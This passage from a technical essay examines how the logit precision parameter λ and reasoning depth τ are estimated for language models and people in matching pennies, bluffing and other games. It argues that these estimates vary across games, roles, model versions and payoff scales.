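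The logit rule would describe these errors badly. Suppose the opponent will ask for 60. The right answer is 58, which earns 82 points including the bonus. A player who stops one step short asks for 60 and earns 60, although twelve of the 21 possible requests would have earned more. At any positive λ, the logit rule makes each of those twelve more likely than 60. A researcher who fitted λ to such answers would get a low value and conclude that the model is insensitive to payoffs, when in fact it had miscounted.

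The depth of a model's reasoning also depends on the game and on what the model knows about its opponent. In the other condition, the models got no description of the opponent and could only look up 30 of its past choices. Zhang and Sarkar generated these choices with a logit rule at three levels of precision. At the highest precision, which revealed the opponent's level most clearly, the four models still chose correctly in 80% to 91% of trials of the money-request game. They did so in only 10% to 18% of trials of an auction where everyone pays their bid, and in less than 3% of trials of a bargaining game. If a model's depth changes this much between games, its fitted λ will probably change too, even if its precision is constant.

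### Evidence from the models' reasoning

To see how the models chose, Foster also read 68 of their written replies in full, drawn at random from the games with k = 4 and k = 8 at a base prize of 100 dollars, and recorded the stated reason for each choice. The sample is small and Foster devised the categories of reasons after looking at the replies, but the replies show several different reasons for choosing the same action.

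In each of its 16 replies, Gemma 4 worked out the equilibrium correctly and then picked a single action. As Column, it chose Left in five of ten replies. It reasoned that Row would respond to whatever Column did, so Column would earn 100 dollars either way, and it broke the tie by choosing the action with higher joint earnings. In the other five, it chose Right because it expected Row to go for the large prize and because Right has the larger probability in equilibrium. Claude Haiku's Column replies, described earlier, split similarly.

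Neither of these tie-breaking rules depends on how precisely the model follows Column's own payoffs. If Column expects Row to play Top half the time, as in equilibrium, Left and Right earn Column the same, and every value of λ fits its choices equally well. But at k = 8, Left raises Row's expected payoff by three times the base prize, so a Column player who cares even slightly about Row would prefer Left. If we assume instead that Haiku expected Row to play Top 95% of the time, as Haiku did when it played Row, Right earns Column 0.9 base prizes more than Left. Under that assumption, Haiku's choice of Left in 19% of replies at the 100-dollar base prize gives λ = 1.6.

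Row's choices are just as hard to interpret. In five of its six replies as Row, Qwen3.8 chose Top because it earns more on average if Column's actions are equally likely, and because its largest possible regret is smaller. Regret is how much less an action earns than the best action would have earned against the same move. In three replies, Gemma 4 chose Top because it has the same minimum payoff as Bottom and a higher maximum.

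In a two-by-two game, choosing by even odds and choosing by smallest regret always lead to the same action. If Top is better than Bottom by g against Left and worse by h against Right, both rules pick Top whenever g is larger than h. The rules can differ when the opponent has three actions. If Top is better by 3 against one action and worse by 2 against each of the other two, the even-odds rule picks Bottom, but the smallest-regret rule picks Top because its maximum regret is smaller.

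Some models also reasoned to different depths in the two roles. As Row, Gemini judged Left likely enough to make Top the better choice in eight of ten replies, which matches level 1. As Column, it predicted in all ten replies that Row would go for the large prize and chose Right, which matches level 2. These beliefs contradict each other, because Row should play Bottom if Column always chooses Right. A QRE fit to both roles would describe Gemini poorly, because QRE assumes that each player's beliefs match how the other actually plays.

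A model's written reasoning may not show what produced its choice, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI return only summaries of that reasoning. Choices in the guessing game give more direct evidence of reasoning depth. Kader and Lee asked six models, now several generations old, for 100 guesses each. The three reasoning models (o1-preview, Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) reasoned on average at least one to two levels deeper than the three standard ones (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash).

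Before the experiment, Kader and Lee confirmed that all six models could respond well when told the other players' numbers. The standard models' weaker guesses therefore seem to come from what they expected of others, and a low λ would have wrongly attributed them to poor responses to those expectations. Changing the sampling temperature between 0.25 and 0.75 had little effect on estimated depth of reasoning. Depth therefore looks steadier than λ, at least in this game, although models also reached higher levels after several rounds of feedback.

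Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) try to separate a model's beliefs, its evaluation of the actions and its final choice, using choices and written reasoning from one-shot games. They find that models limit the depth of their reasoning and expect human opponents to play differently from AI opponents. So if a researcher assumes the same beliefs in both cases, a model's estimated λ may depend on whether the prompt calls the opponent a person or an AI.

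Better beliefs can also look like higher precision. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared 411 people with language models in repeated rock-paper-scissors against 15 computer opponents. The leading language models won more often than people did and, according to behavioural models fitted to the choices, this was because they modelled their opponents in a more sophisticated way. An analysis that assumed the same simple beliefs for people and language models might wrongly attribute the difference to λ.

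Researchers can sometimes look for beliefs inside an open-weight model. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect which of two types of opponent the model thought it faced. In the easiest version of the task, probes on the larger models were right more than 75% of the time. However, the models often failed to choose the best response to the beliefs the probes detected. A λ fitted to decoded beliefs would come closer to measuring precision alone, provided the model actually uses those beliefs.

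### Recovering a known preference from human choices

With people, too, researchers rarely know what a player really values, so they can't check whether a wrong model of behaviour has distorted their estimate of it. To get around this, Chui and colleagues had people play 24 three-by-three games once each, for real money. Afterwards they rewrote each payoff as some units of an imaginary good, worth v each, plus a payment. Because they had chosen v themselves, they could test how well different models of behaviour recovered it from the players' choices.

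The table shows the average error for true values of v from 5 to 80.

| Model of behaviour | Average error in v |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 20% to 1,041% |
| QRE | 10% to 14% |
| QRE plus simple rules | 6% to 8% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy plus simple rules | 5% to 6% |

The simple rules describe players who don't think about what the opponent will do. They favour the action with the highest possible payoff, the highest minimum payoff, the fairest outcome or the largest joint earnings, or they choose at random. Several of these reasons also appear in the replies that Foster read. Adding the rules helped more than switching from QRE to a cognitive hierarchy, so treating all non-strategic play as random noise seems to be the more serious mistake. Adding players who only choose at random made QRE much worse when v was small.

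The error of 10% to 14% is modest, but the payments in these games gave λ a fixed scale, since a point of payment was worth the same whatever v was. Most studies of language models lack this advantage. When Chui and colleagues removed the payments, every payoff was a multiple of v, so the data could determine only λ times v, and estimates of v were wrong by up to a factor of ten. Measuring a language model's concern for the other player raises the same difficulty, so it also requires payoffs that vary in more than one way.

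### Using λ as a summary

λ can still be useful when it absorbs these other influences. An engineer who wants to know how often a model will take the action with the higher payoff may not need to know whether the model reasons at level 1, minimises regret or favours large numbers. One λ, fitted with a stated rule for payoffs and beliefs, is enough for that purpose if it predicts those choices well. Economists call such a number reduced-form, meaning that it summarises a pattern in behaviour without identifying the cause.

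Pechon-Elkins and Chun take this position about their own estimates, so they don't compare them with human estimates. I think this is reasonable. A single number is also more practical than a model with separate terms for altruism, depth of reasoning and simple rules, because a small set of games is usually not enough to estimate them all.

A λ fitted to constant-sum games includes the factor 1 − α, so it can predict a partly altruistic model's choices in other constant-sum games but will underestimate how reliably the model takes the better action when both players' interests coincide. Similarly, a λ fitted under the assumption of even odds will mislead in games where the model reasons a step further. A fitted λ is therefore most trustworthy in games that resemble those in the battery. It should at least predict choices better than a method that ignores payoffs, but Pechon-Elkins and Chun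 found that a model's own past bluffing rate predicted new bluffing choices as well as or better than any QRE model they tried.

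## Estimates for language models and how they vary between games

In the published estimates, neither a model's λ nor the ranking of models by λ stays roughly the same from game to game. At least the ranking should be stable if λ describes a model and not just its play in one particular game. However, some of the variation comes from how researchers made the estimates, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much the models' behaviour itself varies.

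### Reasoning levels in thirteen games

Jia and colleagues had 22 models play 13 games, 30 times each. These were three competitive games, three stag hunts, three prisoner's dilemmas, one game in which the players move in turn, and three in which a player lacks information about the payoffs. The paper calls the competitive games zero-sum, although the payoffs in some cells do not sum to zero. Most prompts told the model to maximise the number it got from the payoff table, and all told it to answer without showing its reasoning. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are several generations old.

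The table shows τ, the average depth of reasoning in the fitted truncated QRE, for six of the models.

| Model | Competitive game | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Game with two possible payoff tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 4.741 | 2.800 | 0.143 | 4.225 |
| GPT-o3-mini | 1.309 | 3.550 | 3.352 | 4.225 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.075 | 3.550 | 2.718 | 4.225 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.599 | 2.398 | 2.564 | 0.405 |
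| GPT-4o | 1.543 | 0.602 | 1.665 | 1.973 |
| Granite 3.1 MoE | 1.098 | 3.396 | 3.895 | 2.119 |

GPT-o1 has the highest τ of all 22 models in the competitive game and the lowest in the prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest τ in the competitive game and ties for the highest in the stag hunt. Granite 3.1 MoE, which has only 3 billion parameters, has the highest τ in the prisoner's dilemma.

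Rank correlations calculated from the published values show the same thing across all 22 models. A correlation of 1 would mean that two games put the models in the same order, and 0 that the two orders are unrelated. The correlation is 0.32 between the competitive game and the stag hunt, 0.34 between the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, and −0.07 between the competitive game and the prisoner's dilemma. With 22 models, a correlation below about 0.42 could be due to chance. Two versions of the competitive game, one with payoffs about twice as large as the other, have a correlation of only 0.40. Since these two versions are so similar, I suspect much of the difference in order comes from noise in the estimates.

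Asking for step-by-step reasoning also changed the values. For Claude 3 Opus, τ rose from 1.131 to 4.264 in the competitive game but fell from 3.390 to 0.270 in the stag hunt.

### A ceiling at 4.225

The value 4.225 or 4.226 appears 14 times in the main results, always in games with two actions. It is very probably a limit of the estimator.

Suppose a model always takes the better of two actions. If γ, the precision that each level adds, is large, players at level 1 and above take that action for certain, while level-0 players take it half the time. Level 0 has a share of exp(−τ), so the predicted probability of the better action is 1 − exp(−τ)/2. This keeps rising as τ grows, so the best-fitting τ should be infinite. But software has to stop counting levels somewhere. If it stops at level 10 and doesn't rescale the shares, a large τ puts some players above level 10, where the software loses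 them. The likelihood then peaks where τ¹⁰ = 10!/2, which gives τ = 4.2255. Jia and colleagues do not state their cut-off, but a match this close is unlikely to be a coincidence. (The few higher values, such as GPT-o1's 4.741, come from games with three actions, where this calculation doesn't apply.)

The same reasoning explains some of the lowest values. Below the ceiling, the formula becomes:

τ = −ln(2 × share of worse choices)

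A model that makes the better choice in 17 of 30 runs has a τ of 0.143, which is exactly GPT-o1's value in the prisoner's dilemma. Sixteen of 30 gives 0.069, GPT-o1's value in the version with a harsher punishment for defecting. So GPT-o1 probably defected in slightly more than half of its runs and cooperated in the rest. Its τ near zero may therefore reflect a split between two reasonable goals rather than an absence of strategic thought.

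At the high end, a model that picks the better option 28 times out of 30 gets a τ of about 2.0, while 29 gives 2.7 and 30 gives the ceiling of 4.2. One or two answers can therefore move a model from the middle of the ranking to the top. Even a perfect record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any τ above about 1.7. The published table gives no margins of error.

A model can also reach the ceiling without reasoning deeply. In the game with two possible payoff tables, the model doesn't know which table applies, but its first action is better in both, whatever the other player does. In one table, the first action's payoff is 10 or 5 and the second's is 7 or 3. In the other, the first action's payoff is 8 or 6 and the second's is 5 or 2. A model that notices that the first action is always better gets a reasoning level of 4.225 without thinking about its opponent.

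### Why separate fits do not test transfer

Jia and colleagues fitted τ and γ separately to each of the thirteen games, which gives 26 numbers for each model. They never used a pair fitted to one game to predict choices in another. A researcher could test transfer by fitting one pair to twelve games and using it to predict choices in the thirteenth.

Comparing the separate estimates can't replace that test. Different pairs of τ and γ can fit the same choices, so τ might vary widely between games even though a single shared pair would have predicted all of them well. τ could also stay constant while changes in γ completely alter the predictions.

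In this framework, γ is meant to account for context and τ to measure the model's own reasoning ability, so τ should vary little between games. For GPT-o1, however, it ranged from 0.069 to 4.741. The noise and the ceiling weaken this evidence, but on these data τ can't be treated as a fixed trait of the model.

### A bluffing game and a prisoner's dilemma

Pechon-Elkins and Chun estimated λ itself, in two games. The table gives their corrected values for the five models with usable data in both.

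| Model | λ in the bluffing game | 95% interval | λ in the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 0.93 to 1.31 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.73 to 1.00 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.70 to 0.86 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 0.56 to 0.68 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0 |

In the bluffing game, the estimates clearly separate some of the models. GPT-4o-mini has a temperature of 0.9 points and Claude Haiku has a temperature of 1.9, and their intervals are far apart. In the prisoner's dilemma, all five estimates are zero. The estimate for GPT-5-mini is also zero in that game, but its bluffing data were unusable because the parser had supplied most of its answers.

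The zeros come from steady cooperation, not erratic play, because the payoff formula counts cooperation as a mistake. GPT-4o-mini, which has the highest λ in the bluffing game, was the most consistent cooperator. The average of its two λ values would not describe its play in either game.

The λ values also depend heavily on the estimator. The first release's analysis of the same bluffing games gave 0.606 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.047 for Claude Haiku. A later correction nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's value and multiplied Haiku's by eleven, though the five models stayed in the same order.

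The main change was that the corrected estimator counts claims below the player's secret number as available actions, whereas the first considered only claims at or above it. The prompt forbids these lower claims, and the models made them in at most 3.2% of their answers. Obeying this rule therefore probably raises the new λ, even though doing so has little to do with weighing payoffs.

### A fixed bluffing rate as a rival

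In the corrected paper, Pechon-Elkins and Chun then tested whether the fitted λ helps to predict choices in games left out of the fit. They took every round in which the secret number was 3 or less and recorded only whether the model bluffed. They fitted each candidate to 70% of the games, scored it on the other 30%, and repeated this with five different splits.

The simplest candidate was a fixed-propensity baseline, which predicts the same chance of a bluff in every round. Another used no data and always predicted a two-thirds chance, the equilibrium bluffing rate for secret numbers of 3 or less. The table converts the published scores into the probability that each candidate typically assigned to the model's actual choice, which would be 50% for a coin toss.

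| Model | Observed bluff rate | Fixed propensity | Always two thirds | Fitted QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 69.6% | 36.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 54.6% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 54.4% | 54.3% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | 52.2% | 52.5% | 50.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 53.8% | 54.1% | 50.0% |

For every model, the fitted QRE predicted this two-way choice little or no better than a coin flip. The best-fitting λ fell to zero for almost all of them, including those whose λ was clearly positive when fitted to all six claims.

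The payoff formula may explain this. Under its starting assumption that the opponent challenges 40% of the time, a false claim of 6 is worth 3.2 points and an honest claim is worth the secret number plus 0.24. Bluffing is therefore better by about 2 points when the number is 1 and by about 1 point when it is 2, and makes almost no difference at 3. Claude Haiku bluffed more often as this advantage shrank, 50% of the time at 1, 82% at 2 and 88% at 3. GPT-4o-mini rarely bluffed at any of these numbers. No positive λ can describe either pattern well.

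When the secret number is high, honesty has the higher payoff under the same formula. With a secret 5, telling the truth is worth 5.24 points and claiming 6 is worth 3.2. The six-claim fit includes these rounds and counts truthful choices in them as following the payoffs. This is probably why GPT-4o-mini, the model that bluffed least, has the highest λ.

The equilibrium strategy did no better at predicting individual choices. It always bluffs at 1 and 2 and never at 3, and the models' choices agreed with it only 29% to 56% of the time. The constant two thirds did well for three models only because their rates happened to be close to it.

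This comparison puts QRE at a disadvantage because the payoff formula doesn't match the game the models played and the QRE candidate had no term for a general inclination to bluff. A fairer alternative would combine a fixed propensity to bluff with a response to the correct payoffs. The result shows only that this λ adds no information beyond how often a model bluffs, and payoffs may still affect bluffing. The comparison also favored the baseline because the games it predicted had the same rules and payoffs as the games used to fit it.

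### One model, two prizes, many values

Foster did not estimate λ, but the published choice shares in asymmetric matching pennies are enough to calculate it for current models. When Claude Haiku 5.5 reasoned before answering, it chose Top in 98.6% of replies at k = 4 and 95.0% at k = 8. In the other role, it chose Left in 19.4% of replies at k = 4 and 16.7% at k = 8.

All the payoffs are multiples of the base prize u, so the calculation gives the product λu, which has no units. Dividing the log odds of a choice by its payoff advantage gives:

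Row: λu = ln(P(Top)/P(Bottom)) / (k·P(Left) − 1)

Column: λu = ln(P(Left)/P(Right)) / (1 − 2·P(Top))

The results depend on what Haiku is supposed to have expected of its opponent.

| Assumed belief | Row, k = 4 | Row, k = 8 | Column, k = 4 | Column, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku's own observed shares in the other role | −19 | 8.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Even odds | 4.3 | 1.0 | undefined | undefined |
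| Equilibrium, one λ for both roles | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

These are calculations from shares pooled over three base prizes, not estimates that Foster published.

Row's value changes sign between k = 4 and k = 8 when Row's beliefs are set to Column's observed shares. At k = 4, Column played Left slightly less than a quarter of the time, which made Bottom better by 0.22 base prizes. Row nearly always chose Top, so its value is negative, and an estimator that does not allow negative values would give zero. At k = 8, Column played Left slightly more than an eighth of the time, which made Top better by 0.33 base prizes, so the same behavior gives a large positive value. These small payoff gaps are uncertain. With 360 replies per role, sampling error in Column's share alone would allow Row's value to be anywhere from −11 to −77 at k = 4, and from about 5 to over 100 at k = 8.

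If we assume even odds, λu no longer changes sign, but it still falls by a factor of four between k = 4 and k = 8. Top's advantage triples over the same range, so the logit rule predicts that mistakes become much rarer. At λu = 4.3, it predicts fewer than one mistake in 300,000 replies at k = 8, but Haiku chose Bottom in 5% of its replies. Fitting a single value to both games gives a λu of about 1.75, which predicts 85% Top at k = 4 and 99.5% at k = 8, but Haiku chose Top less often at k = 8 than at k = 4.

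Solving for equilibrium gives the most stable estimates of λ, 2.1 and 1.7, but the model fits badly, predicting Top 66% of the time at k = 4 and 83% at k = 8. A stable λ therefore does not prove that the logit rule describes the player.

Column's values under observed beliefs, 1.5 and 1.8, look more encouraging, but Column faced effectively the same decision in both games. Its payoffs do not depend on k, and Row chose Top nearly all the time in each game.

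The other five models give similar results. The table uses even odds for Row and observed shares for Column.

| Model | Row, k = 4 | Row, k = 8 | Column, k = 4 | Column, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 5.1 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
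| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.6 | 1.5 | infinite | infinite |

When the prize doubles, λu for the Row role falls by at least two thirds in five of the six models, but more than doubles for Gemini. Haiku and Gemini swap third and last place. Changing the role affects the estimates as much as changing the prize. Nemotron looks reasonably precise as Row but almost random as Column, where it mostly chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Gemini's estimated precision as Column is infinite because it never chose Left.

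### When even a refitted λ fits poorly

Even when λ is refitted for each game, the resulting equilibrium can describe language models' choices badly. For *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) collected 201,600 single choices from six models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using the twelve two-by-two games that Selten and Chmura had earlier run with people.

The study pairs each model with every model and with the human players, and fits a separate λ to each pairing in each game. It measures misfit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's actual frequency to its fitted probability, and is zero when the fit is perfect.

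| Players | Pairings fitted | Misfit of logit QRE | Misfit of correlated QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 12 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| AI with AI | 432 | 0.243 | 0.235 |
| People with AI | 144 | 0.089 | 0.100 |

Logit QRE fits the AI pairings about 26 times worse than the human ones. The probability it predicts for an outcome is typically 99% of the actual frequency in human pairings, but only 78% in AI pairings. The fit for mixed pairings falls in between, although no person played against a model, because Zhao and colleagues created these pairings by combining choice frequencies they had observed separately.

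Near-deterministic choices are a likely reason for the poor fit. All twelve games have only a mixed equilibrium, like asymmetric matching pennies. In that game, a QRE with a shared λ can't produce the lopsided shares described earlier. At k = 4, for instance, it never predicts a share for Top above about 68%. By the same measure, Haiku's shares in that game have a misfit of 0.39 at k = 4 and 0.08 at k = 8, comparable to the average for the OpenAI models. People's choices are also easier to fit because the data average over many individuals, who repeated each game and could learn.

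The paper's own proposal, correlated QRE, lets the two players' choices depend on each other. In this model, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and there is a limit on how much a player could gain by ignoring the recommendation. The model's prediction is the joint distribution closest to uniform that satisfies these limits. The most flexible version has a separate limit for each action of each player, which makes four parameters in a two-by-two game, but it reduces the misfit for AI pairings by only 3%. All these models were scored on the same choices they were fitted to, so the extra parameters should have helped more if the simpler models fit poorly because they lacked a more flexible kind of noise.

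In seven larger games, with three to seven actions per player, correlated QRE fitted better in 111 of 147 pairings and logit QRE fitted better in 24. Logit QRE did well in a three-action game with a single pure equilibrium. Some GPT-5 pairings played that equilibrium 98% to 99% of the time, a rate that nearly any high λ can reproduce.

### New versions and repeat runs

A λ measured today is of limited use if the next version of the model has a different one. The estimates by Jia and colleagues include one model and its direct successor, DeepSeek-V2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The newer model has a lower τ in seven games and a higher one in six. For example, τ fell from 1.108 to 0.142 in the competitive game and rose from 1.455 to 3.410 in a signalling game. A user could not have predicted from the old model's values whether τ would rise or fall in a given game.

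Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, the successors of two of their original models, in 20 bluffing games each. They report that λ does not consistently rise or fall across versions. The Kimi comparison is uninformative because the parser had supplied nearly all of the original model's moves. The only usable comparison is between the two DeepSeek models, which were measured with the older estimator and played only against copies of themselves.

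A little evidence suggests that Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour is repeatable under fixed conditions but sensitive to the opponent. In two separate batches of ten bluffing games against itself, it bluffed 59% and 55% of the time when its secret number was 3 or less, a difference well within chance. In the main experiment, where it also faced other models, the rate was 73%. All of these games took place within three days in February 2026, so they can't show whether a provider's later changes would alter the result. The paper gives no λ for the small batches.

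Nobody can now repeat the measurement for the two models with the highest λ in the bluffing game, because OpenAI has retired GPT-4o-mini and Google has shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Comparison with people

The first release of the study by Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared the models' λ with a range of λ values for humans. The corrected version removes the comparison because λ depends on the units of payoff, the sampling temperature and, in this study, a payoff formula that no human experiment used.

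Comparing Haiku's precision in Foster's game with human estimates can be misleading, because Haiku could appear as rational as people or much less so, depending on its role. The human estimates cited earlier lie between about 4 and 16, with payoffs from 0 to 1. On that scale, Haiku's precision as Row is about 13 at k = 4 and 7 at k = 8 if it expects even odds, which is within the human range. As Column, its precision is between 1.5 and 1.8, far below that range.

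Jia and colleagues compare models with people in a single game, which at least keeps the payoffs the same. In 17 cases, a model with a particular prompt had a higher τ than the human sample. But the human τ describes differences in how far people reason, while a model's τ describes differences between repeated answers from one system. A higher τ also doesn't mean higher earnings, because the best depth of reasoning depends on how deeply the opponents reason.

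The most defensible comparison uses the same game, assumed beliefs and formula. Goeree and Holt's students provide one at k = 8, where they chose Top 96% of the time and Left 16%. If Row is assumed to expect Left and Right with equal probability, λu is 1.06 for the students and 0.98 for Haiku. If Column is assumed to expect Row's observed choice shares, λu is 1.80 for the students and 1.79 for Haiku. These close matches add no information beyond the choice shares, which were almost identical.

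The students' λ wasn't constant either. At k = 1.1, where only 8% chose Top, Row's λu under even odds is 5.4, about five times the value at k = 8. Column's is 1.65, close to the 1.80 at k = 8, even though Row's behaviour had reversed between the two games. The students' Column values are better evidence of stability than Haiku's, because the students faced two really different decisions. But with only 25 players in each role, the 1.65 could easily be off by 1 in either direction.

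## What happens when payoffs are scaled up or down

The logit rule uses λ only in the product λ × expected payoff. Suppose a researcher multiplies every payoff in a game by s and the player's choices stay the same. The new estimate λ′ then has to satisfy

λ′ × (s × payoff) = λ × payoff, so λ′ = λ/s

and the temperature, 1/λ, becomes s times as large. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, point out that their estimated temperature would be 100 times as high in pennies as in dollars. Pechon-Elkins and Chun state the same rule for language models.

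Stating a prize in cents instead of dollars changes only the units. Raising it from 10 dollars to 1,000 dollars changes the stakes, which may change how the player chooses. If λ is fixed, the temperature is a fixed sum of money, so the player picks the option with the highest expected payoff more often as the stakes rise. If the normalised precision (λ multiplied by a measure of payoff size) is fixed instead, the temperature is a fixed fraction of the stakes, and play doesn't change.

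When payoffs are multiplied by s, λ may change in proportion to s^(−e). The exponent e is 0 if λ stays fixed and 1 if the normalised precision stays fixed, and values in between give intermediate cases. The table shows how often a player takes the better of two actions when payoffs are scaled, if the rate is 73% at the original payoffs.

| All payoffs multiplied by | Fixed λ (e = 0) | Intermediate (e = 0.5) | Fixed normalised precision (e = 1) |
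|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 58% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 96% | 73% |

In a quantal response equilibrium, raising the stakes can make a player choose the better option less often. In the k = 8 version of asymmetric matching pennies, Row plays Top 84% of the time when λ = 1 and the base prize is 1. With the same λ and a base prize of 10, Row plays Top only 60% of the time. This is because Column also becomes more precise and plays Left only 13% of the time instead of 33%, which removes most of Top's advantage.

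### Higher stakes for people

*The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior* (McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey, 1999) tested these predictions with real money. In game A, Row earns 90 cents if the players choose Up and Left, 10 cents if they choose Down and Right, and nothing otherwise. Column earns 10 cents whenever Row earns nothing. Game B multiplies Column's payoffs by four, and game C multiplies both players' payoffs by four. All three games have the same Nash equilibrium, in which Row plays Up 50% of the time and Column plays Left 10% of the time.

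The observed shares below are averages of the session results that Goeree and colleagues reprint in their 2002 paper. The fixed-λ column comes from fitting a logit QRE to game A, which gives λ = 0.57 for each cent of payoff, and using that value to predict games B and C. The last column is explained further down.

| Game | Observed (Up, Left) | Fixed λ | Fixed λ with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
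| A | 0.64, 0.23 | 0.68, 0.11 | 0.66, 0.27 |
| B (Column's payoffs × 4) | 0.63, 0.25 | 0.55, 0.10 | 0.58, 0.25 |
| C (both players' payoffs × 4) | 0.59, 0.26 | 0.55, 0.10 | 0.59, 0.23 |

With a fixed λ, quadrupling Column's payoffs should have reduced the frequency of Up by 13 percentage points, but it fell by only about 1. Between games A and C it fell by 5 points, which is in the predicted direction but much less than predicted. McKelvey and colleagues conclude that their data give little support to the predicted effects of payoff size. They also found that the model fitted significantly better when λ could vary between players.

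If we refit λ in each game, using the observed frequencies as beliefs, it falls from game A to game C by a factor of 7.6 for Row and 3.0 for Column. If normalised precision were the same in both games, λ would fall by a factor of 4. The estimates differ between the two roles, but both fit a fixed normalised precision far better than a fixed λ, which would mean no fall.

Later experiments mostly had similar results. *Incentive Magnitude Effects in Experimental Games* (Pulford, Colman and Loomes, 2018) multiplied payoffs by five in games with three or four actions. *Stochastic Equilibria* (Friedman, 2022) lists it among four studies that found no effect of scale. The other three used asymmetric matching pennies, a betting game and a public goods game.

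Friedman also cites three studies that did find effects: one on ultimatum bargaining, one on four-action games that players can solve by eliminating dominated actions, and one on the centipede game. In a centipede game, two players move in turn, and each can either take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. In theory, the first player should take immediately. According to the 2018 introduction by Goeree and colleagues, players take more often when the pot can reach thousands of dollars, though usually not on the first move.

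Friedman's impression is that raising payoffs has little effect unless the increase is very large and the game takes several steps of reasoning. That seems plausible, since more effort helps most in games that reward thinking further ahead. McKelvey and colleagues raised the top prize only from 90 cents to $3.60, so their result is weak evidence about very large sums.

### Risk aversion can look like scale invariance

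A player may respond weakly to larger payoffs because extra money matters less and less to them. Economists often describe this with the utility function U(x) = x^(1−r), where r = 0 means indifference to risk and a higher r means more risk aversion. Multiplying payoffs by s gives

U(s·x) = s^(1−r) · U(x)

With r = 0.43, quadrupling every payoff multiplies the gaps in utility by only 4^0.57 = 2.2. If λ applies to utility and stays fixed, the λ fitted to money amounts will fall as payoffs grow, with an exponent e equal to r. At r = 1, utility is the logarithm of the payoff, so scaling adds the same constant to every utility and choices don't change.

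Goeree and colleagues estimated r and the temperature together for three sets of matching pennies experiments, and found r to be 0.42, 0.44 and 0.43. The 0.43 is from the experiment by McKelvey and colleagues, and it explains why Column players there chose Left much more often than the Nash rate of 10%. A Row player with this r is indifferent between Up and Down when Column plays Left 22% of the time, close to the observed 23% to 26%.

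The last column of the table above uses their estimates and assumes that they set the utility of the largest payoff, 360 cents, to 1. The risk-averse model fits much better than the risk-neutral one, partly because it has two parameters fitted to all the games instead of one fitted to game A. They emphasise that it predicts almost no effect from scaling up Row's payoffs between games B and C, but the risk-neutral λ fitted to game A also predicts no change there. The step from A to B is more informative, and there the risk-averse model still predicts a fall of 8 points in Up that did not happen.

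Better evidence for risk aversion comes from a game they designed to test for it. Each player chose between a safe action, worth 160 or 200 cents, and a risky one, worth 10 or 370 cents. They prove that if players are risk-neutral, Column must choose the risky action at least half the time in any QRE, whatever the noise level. People chose it 35% of the time overall, and less than half the time in each of the six sessions. When the same people chose between lotteries with these payoffs, their choices gave an r of 0.31.

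The temperature was much less stable than r. It ranged from 0.010 to 0.150 across the three sets of experiments, although Goeree and colleagues had tried to put the payoffs on comparable scales. They suspect that payoff scale, subjects and procedures still differed enough to cause this variation. So even careful normalisation may not make λ comparable between experiments.

### Larger prizes in the prompt

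When Foster made the base prize ten times as large, no model's average share of Top or Left changed by more than 4.4 percentage points at any sampling temperature Foster kept. Some individual results changed, but they showed no trend.

| Share of Left as Column, k = 8 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, immediate answers | 20.8% | 39.8% | 24.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning | 17.5% | 32.5% | 19.2% |

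Gemma 4's jump at 100 dollars is too large to be chance, given 480 replies per prize, and it appeared at every sampling temperature. Luna's jump is based on 120 replies per prize and could be partly luck, since it is one of the most extreme of many results. Foster concludes that the prize amount affects choices the way letters and listing order do, rather than as an incentive.

A fixed λ would predict Claude Haiku's choices as Column badly when the prizes are scaled. At k = 8, Haiku chose Left in 17% of its replies, pooled across all three prizes, which implies a λu of about 1.8 if Haiku expected Row to play Top 95% of the time. Suppose a researcher had obtained that figure from the 10-dollar games alone, giving a λ of 0.18 per dollar. With a base prize of 1,000 dollars, Right is better by 900 dollars, so the natural log odds against Left would be about 160 and the predicted probability of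 Left would be around 10^(−70). A λ fitted at 1,000 dollars would fail in the other direction, predicting nearly 50% Left at 10 dollars.

If Haiku instead expected Row to play Top half the time, Column's two actions had the same expected payoff at every prize, so neither hypothesis predicts a change.

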